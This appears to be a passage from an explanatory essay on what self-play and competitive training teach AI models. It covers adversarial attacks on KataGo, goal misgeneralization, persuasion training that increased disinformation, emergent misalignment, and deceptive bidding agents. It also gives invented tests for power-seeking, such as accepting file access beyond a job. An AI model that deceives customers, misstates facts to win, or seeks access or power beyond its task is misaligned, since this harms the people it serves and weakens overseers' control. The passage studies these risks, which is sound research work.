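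The adversary loses to amateur Go players, but it beats KataGo by encouraging it to form a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounding and capturing the ring. KataGo misjudges how much danger the ring is in. The same adversary also beat some other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts have learned to win this way without a computer's help.

To find the weakness, Wang and colleagues trained the adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict its replies. This training rewarded the adversary for exploiting one particular opponent. Copies of KataGo playing each other were less likely to find the weakness, because a program that evaluates rings as safe is unlikely to attack them. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues had used a similar method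 to beat the simulated humanoids that Bansal and colleagues trained by self-play, but those were weak players by human standards.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences by training new adversaries against each. The first came from KataGo's developer, who had already begun starting a small share of self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions that contained rings. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary and a defender took turns to improve. The last replaced KataGo's usual type of network, which processes the board through small local patches, with a transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The third column gives the number of positions the defender could examine before each move.

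| Defence | Adversary's win rate | Defender's search |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in self-play, December 2023 network | 91% | 512 |
| Ring positions in self-play, May 2024 network | 56% | 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, adversary new to the defender | 81% | 512 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence, last adversary in the series | 42% | 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 78% | 65,536 |

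The defences worked well against attacks the defender had already faced, but new adversaries found variations that a person would see as the same trick. The adversary in the first row used a different trick. It induced KataGo to give away two stones, apparently as if KataGo could then take one back, although a rule against repeating a position forbade the recapture. Training that adversary took only 6% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

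The defences still made attacks harder. The adversary that won 81% of games in the third row won only 4% when the defender could examine 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, but finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

They ruled out the usual type of network as the only cause and named self-play as a likely one, because playing an opponent with the same strength and way of thinking may discourage exploration. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) later compared a conventional network with one that alternated conventional and transformer layers. On 24 of Wang and colleagues' games, the probability of a successful attack was 70% for the conventional network and 24% for the mixed one. Both networks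 had learned from a million human games, so a program can have this weakness without self-play. The test used existing attacks, however, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had also looked good against such attacks.

According to KataGo's training site, the project began moving its self-play to transformer networks in August 2026. Apparently no one has published an attempt to attack the new networks yet. Since Tseng and colleagues' transformer had the same weakness, the change alone is unlikely to remove it.

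*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play. In Connect Four and the simpler game of Chomp, where a solver can identify the right moves, an AlphaZero-style agent can win very often and still miss them. A high win rate therefore does not guarantee that a strategy will work against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

Training against an opponent that searches for faults can produce robustness that carries over to other attacks. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025), a language model trained against an attacking model also became more resistant to established attacks that were not part of its training.

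### One score, two possible aims

KataGo is presumably still trying to win when it loses to its adversaries. An agent can also keep its skills in a new setting but pursue an aim other than the one training was meant to teach, which is called goal misgeneralization.

The classic demonstration, from 2021, used CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles. Lauro Langosco and colleagues rewarded agents for reaching a coin, which during training always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still handled the obstacles well but often ran past the coin to the end of the level, because they had learned to go right.

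This was ordinary reinforcement learning with no opponent, but the same problem can arise in self-play. While the coin lay at the end, going for the coin and going for the end earned the same reward, so the score could not show which aim an agent had learned. Suppose the coin lies somewhere else in a share ε of the training levels, and an agent that heads for the end always misses it there. If reaching the coin is worth 1, the agent averages

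1 − ε,

while an agent that looks for the coin averages 1. With ε = 0.02, the difference is only 0.02. Training has some reason to prefer the coin-seeker, but a weak one.

A game of conquest raises the same difficulty with higher stakes. A player can win by taking territory, which also weakens its rivals and gives it more options. As long as these outcomes occur together, an agent could score well whether it aims to win, gain territory, weaken others or keep its options open. In the earlier choice between holding, growing and raiding, all three moves won under the majority rule, so an agent that habitually raided would have scored the same as one that left its rival alone.

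Training against improving opponents removes some of this ambiguity, because it selects against aims that lead to losses, just as it selects against tactics that do. It doesn't select for or against aims that would make a difference only after the game.

Designers can also vary the rules. In one of GameSmith's invented games, a player who completes a line loses instead of winning. An agent that trains on hundreds of such games can't rely on lines, cards or territory, because the only thing every game rewards is meeting its own winning condition. This makes the agent less likely to become attached to any one resource. But the training could teach it either to try to win at everything or to follow the rules it is given, which lead to very different behaviour outside a game.

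### Competing for an audience

In business or politics, winning often means persuading people. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when language models learn from success at persuasion. They had two open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories.

For each product, candidate or story, the model wrote two competing messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini with different personalities, each chose the one they preferred. The researchers trained the model to produce the majority's choice. In the version reported here, they also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. They tested it on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories, and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

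| Task and measure | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sales: wins against the untrained model | 50.5% | 55.9% |
| Sales: misrepresentation, before → after | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections: wins against the untrained model | 53.0% | 54.9% |
| Elections: disinformation, before → after | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric, before → after | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
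| Social media: wins against the untrained model | 57.5% | 52.4% |
| Social media: disinformation, before → after | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour, before → after | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten comparisons, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. In one sales pitch, the trained model described a watch case as silicone, though the product description didn't mention the material. Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons.

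El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as a 188.6% rise in disinformation for Qwen's social media posts, but most of the absolute changes are small. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 39.6%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 13. Qwen's sales also barely improved, so in that case the model does not seem to have become more successful by being less honest. Llama's posts became both more popular and more accurate. The experiment shows that competing for approval can make a model less honest but does not always do so.

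This is close to self-play, because two messages from the same model compete and the winner becomes training data. But the researchers ran only one round, so no opponent improved in response. A rival that could point out false claims might have made lying less successful, or might have taught the models to lie more carefully.

The results are also only indirect evidence of the model's aims. A model that invented a silicone case might have learned to deceive customers, or just to write the sort of detail audiences like. The test used new items within the tasks the model had practised, so it doesn't show whether the model became less truthful about anything else.

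### Does deceit spread?

Evidence from training other than self-play suggests that one kind of misconduct can spread to others. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. Afterwards, the model gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and asserted that AI should enslave humans. It gave misaligned answers to about 20% of unrelated questions, compared with none before.

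Betley and colleagues used no game or opponent, and their model learned by imitating examples, but the result makes it harder to assume that what a language model learns in one context will stay there. They also found that the effect largely disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. Learning to bluff in poker might likewise spread less than learning to cheat a customer, because a bluff is a legal move that everyone expects. Nobody can infer this from the payoff, since a successful deception earns the same score in either case.

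*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to self-play because its agents compete. It uses 50 scenarios in which two language models bid for a contract. Each model had private information about its true abilities and costs. GPT-4o, acting as the client, received only the bidders' claims. A second copy of GPT-4o, with access to the private information, counted false claims.

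The bidding models could revise their strategies by playing a session, reflecting on what had worked, and rewriting their own instructions. Some received guidance towards honesty or deception, and others received none. In one setting that allowed deception, Qwen3-Max-Preview's win rate rose from 12% to 56% after this process, and it made false claims more often. Ying and colleagues report that models without guidance also drifted towards deception. The deceptive strategies kept working on unfamiliar tasks, where the honest ones often failed.

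The researchers changed only the models' instructions, so the strategy carried over as written text, and deleting that text would presumably have removed it. They also allowed only one rewrite, which is weak support for their claim that deception is an evolutionarily stable strategy, one that alternatives cannot displace. Before any rewrite, and without permission to deceive, the six bidding models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of single-round sessions.

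More recent models also deceive in some games without any special training. *Four Bridges* (2026) describes a new game that gives players a reason to mislead one another. Every frontier model in the experiment did so without being told to, at an average rate of 73%. Rates for individual models ranged from 6% to 100%, so the game's incentives alone don't explain the behaviour. The paper suggests that it depends on how a model interprets those incentives and on dispositions it probably acquired in training.

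These baselines make self-play experiments harder to interpret, because a model that lies in most sessions after training on a competitive game may have lied just as often before. Piche and colleagues provide a comparison, since their models learned to lie to a fixed partner when lying raised the score. But they tested this within their games and did not check whether the models then lied to people asking for ordinary help.

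Some honesty methods carry over into games. *Four Bridges* steered a model by adjusting its internal activity, a technique other researchers had developed for cases in which a model reports on itself. The technique also reduced deception in the new game, and stronger steering reduced it more.

### Four things a game of conquest might teach

Suppose a developer trains a language model by self-play on a complex game of conquest until it plays better than any person, then uses it as an office assistant. Training could have left the model with an aim confined to the game, a tendency to pursue winning beyond the game, a tendency to pursue power beyond the game, or skill without any lasting aim. The following invented tests would help to separate these four possibilities.

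| What training left behind | Instructed to let a beginner win the game | Offered access to files its job doesn't require | Ranked against other assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| An aim confined to the game | Plays to win anyway | Declines | Ignores the ranking |
| A wider taste for winning | Plays to win anyway | Accepts if this helps it to rank higher | Tries to come first |
| A wider taste for power | Loses if that brings it more control elsewhere | Accepts | Tries to come first if a high rank brings control |
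| Skill without a lasting aim | Loses on purpose | Follows its instructions | Follows its instructions |

The four hypothetical models would behave almost the same in the game, where all of them play to win unless someone tells them not to. Real models could also fall between them, or behave differently from one task to the next.

The hide-and-seek agents are the best evidence that an aim learned in a game stays confined to it, because even their building skills barely transferred. But those agents acted only in their arena, and AlphaZero can only choose moves, so neither had the opportunity to pursue a wider aim. A language model uses the same network to play poker, solve equations and answer email, and SPIRAL shows that training on one of these tasks can change how the model does another.

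In the experiments on persuasion and bidding, models gave up some honesty when that helped them succeed. This could reflect a general tendency to pursue winning, but other explanations fit equally well. In each experiment, the researchers rewarded success or told the models to pursue it, so none shows a model trying to win when nobody had asked it to. Training on many different games might make a general tendency to pursue winning more likely than training on one, because the games would have little in common except winning.

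Direct evidence for a wider desire for power is even weaker. The model that learned to write insecure code said that AI should enslave humans, but it had not learned this from a game, and saying it is different from trying to do it. The theoretical argument that power helps with many goals applies more easily to the second outcome. An agent that wants to win at everything would often find extra access or resources useful, so it might accept the files to help it win rather than from a desire for power itself.

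The simplest reading of the reasoning gains in SPIRAL and GameSmith is that the models gained skill without acquiring a lasting aim of winning. Both put the rules of each game in the model's instructions, so a model that followed its instructions would have scored well. The models then did better at mathematics, which has no opponent. But the researchers measured correct answers, and a model with a strong preference for winning could produce those too.

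The missing experiment is fairly simple to describe:

1. Measure how often a language model lies, cheats or accepts unnecessary access in ordinary work.
2. Train one copy by self-play on a game that rewards conquest or deceit, and another on an equally demanding game that does not.
3. Repeat the measurements on both copies, and tell each of them to lose its game on purpose.

No published study seems to have done all of this. The second copy matters because any further training can change a model's behaviour. Without it, researchers could mistake the effects of extra training for the effects of conquest.

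Until someone runs such a test, a designer can't count on any of the four outcomes. This is a problem for someone who wants a capable strategist with no ambitions of its own, and equally for someone who wants a model that seeks power everywhere. The second designer might spend months on self-play and get only an excellent player of one game.

The harmful designer's failure would not make the model safe. If the model has gained strategic skill without a lasting aim, anyone who can instruct it can give it one. If it has gained a general tendency to try to win, it may cause harm that the designer neither wanted nor expected.

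A harmful designer can also repeat the training. Suppose, for illustration, that each run has an independent 10% chance of producing a model that seeks power more broadly. Over 20 runs, the chance of getting at least one such model is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, though the designer would still need a test good enough to recognise it. A careful developer who trains only once has a 10% chance of getting such a model, and needs an equally good test to notice it before deploying the model.
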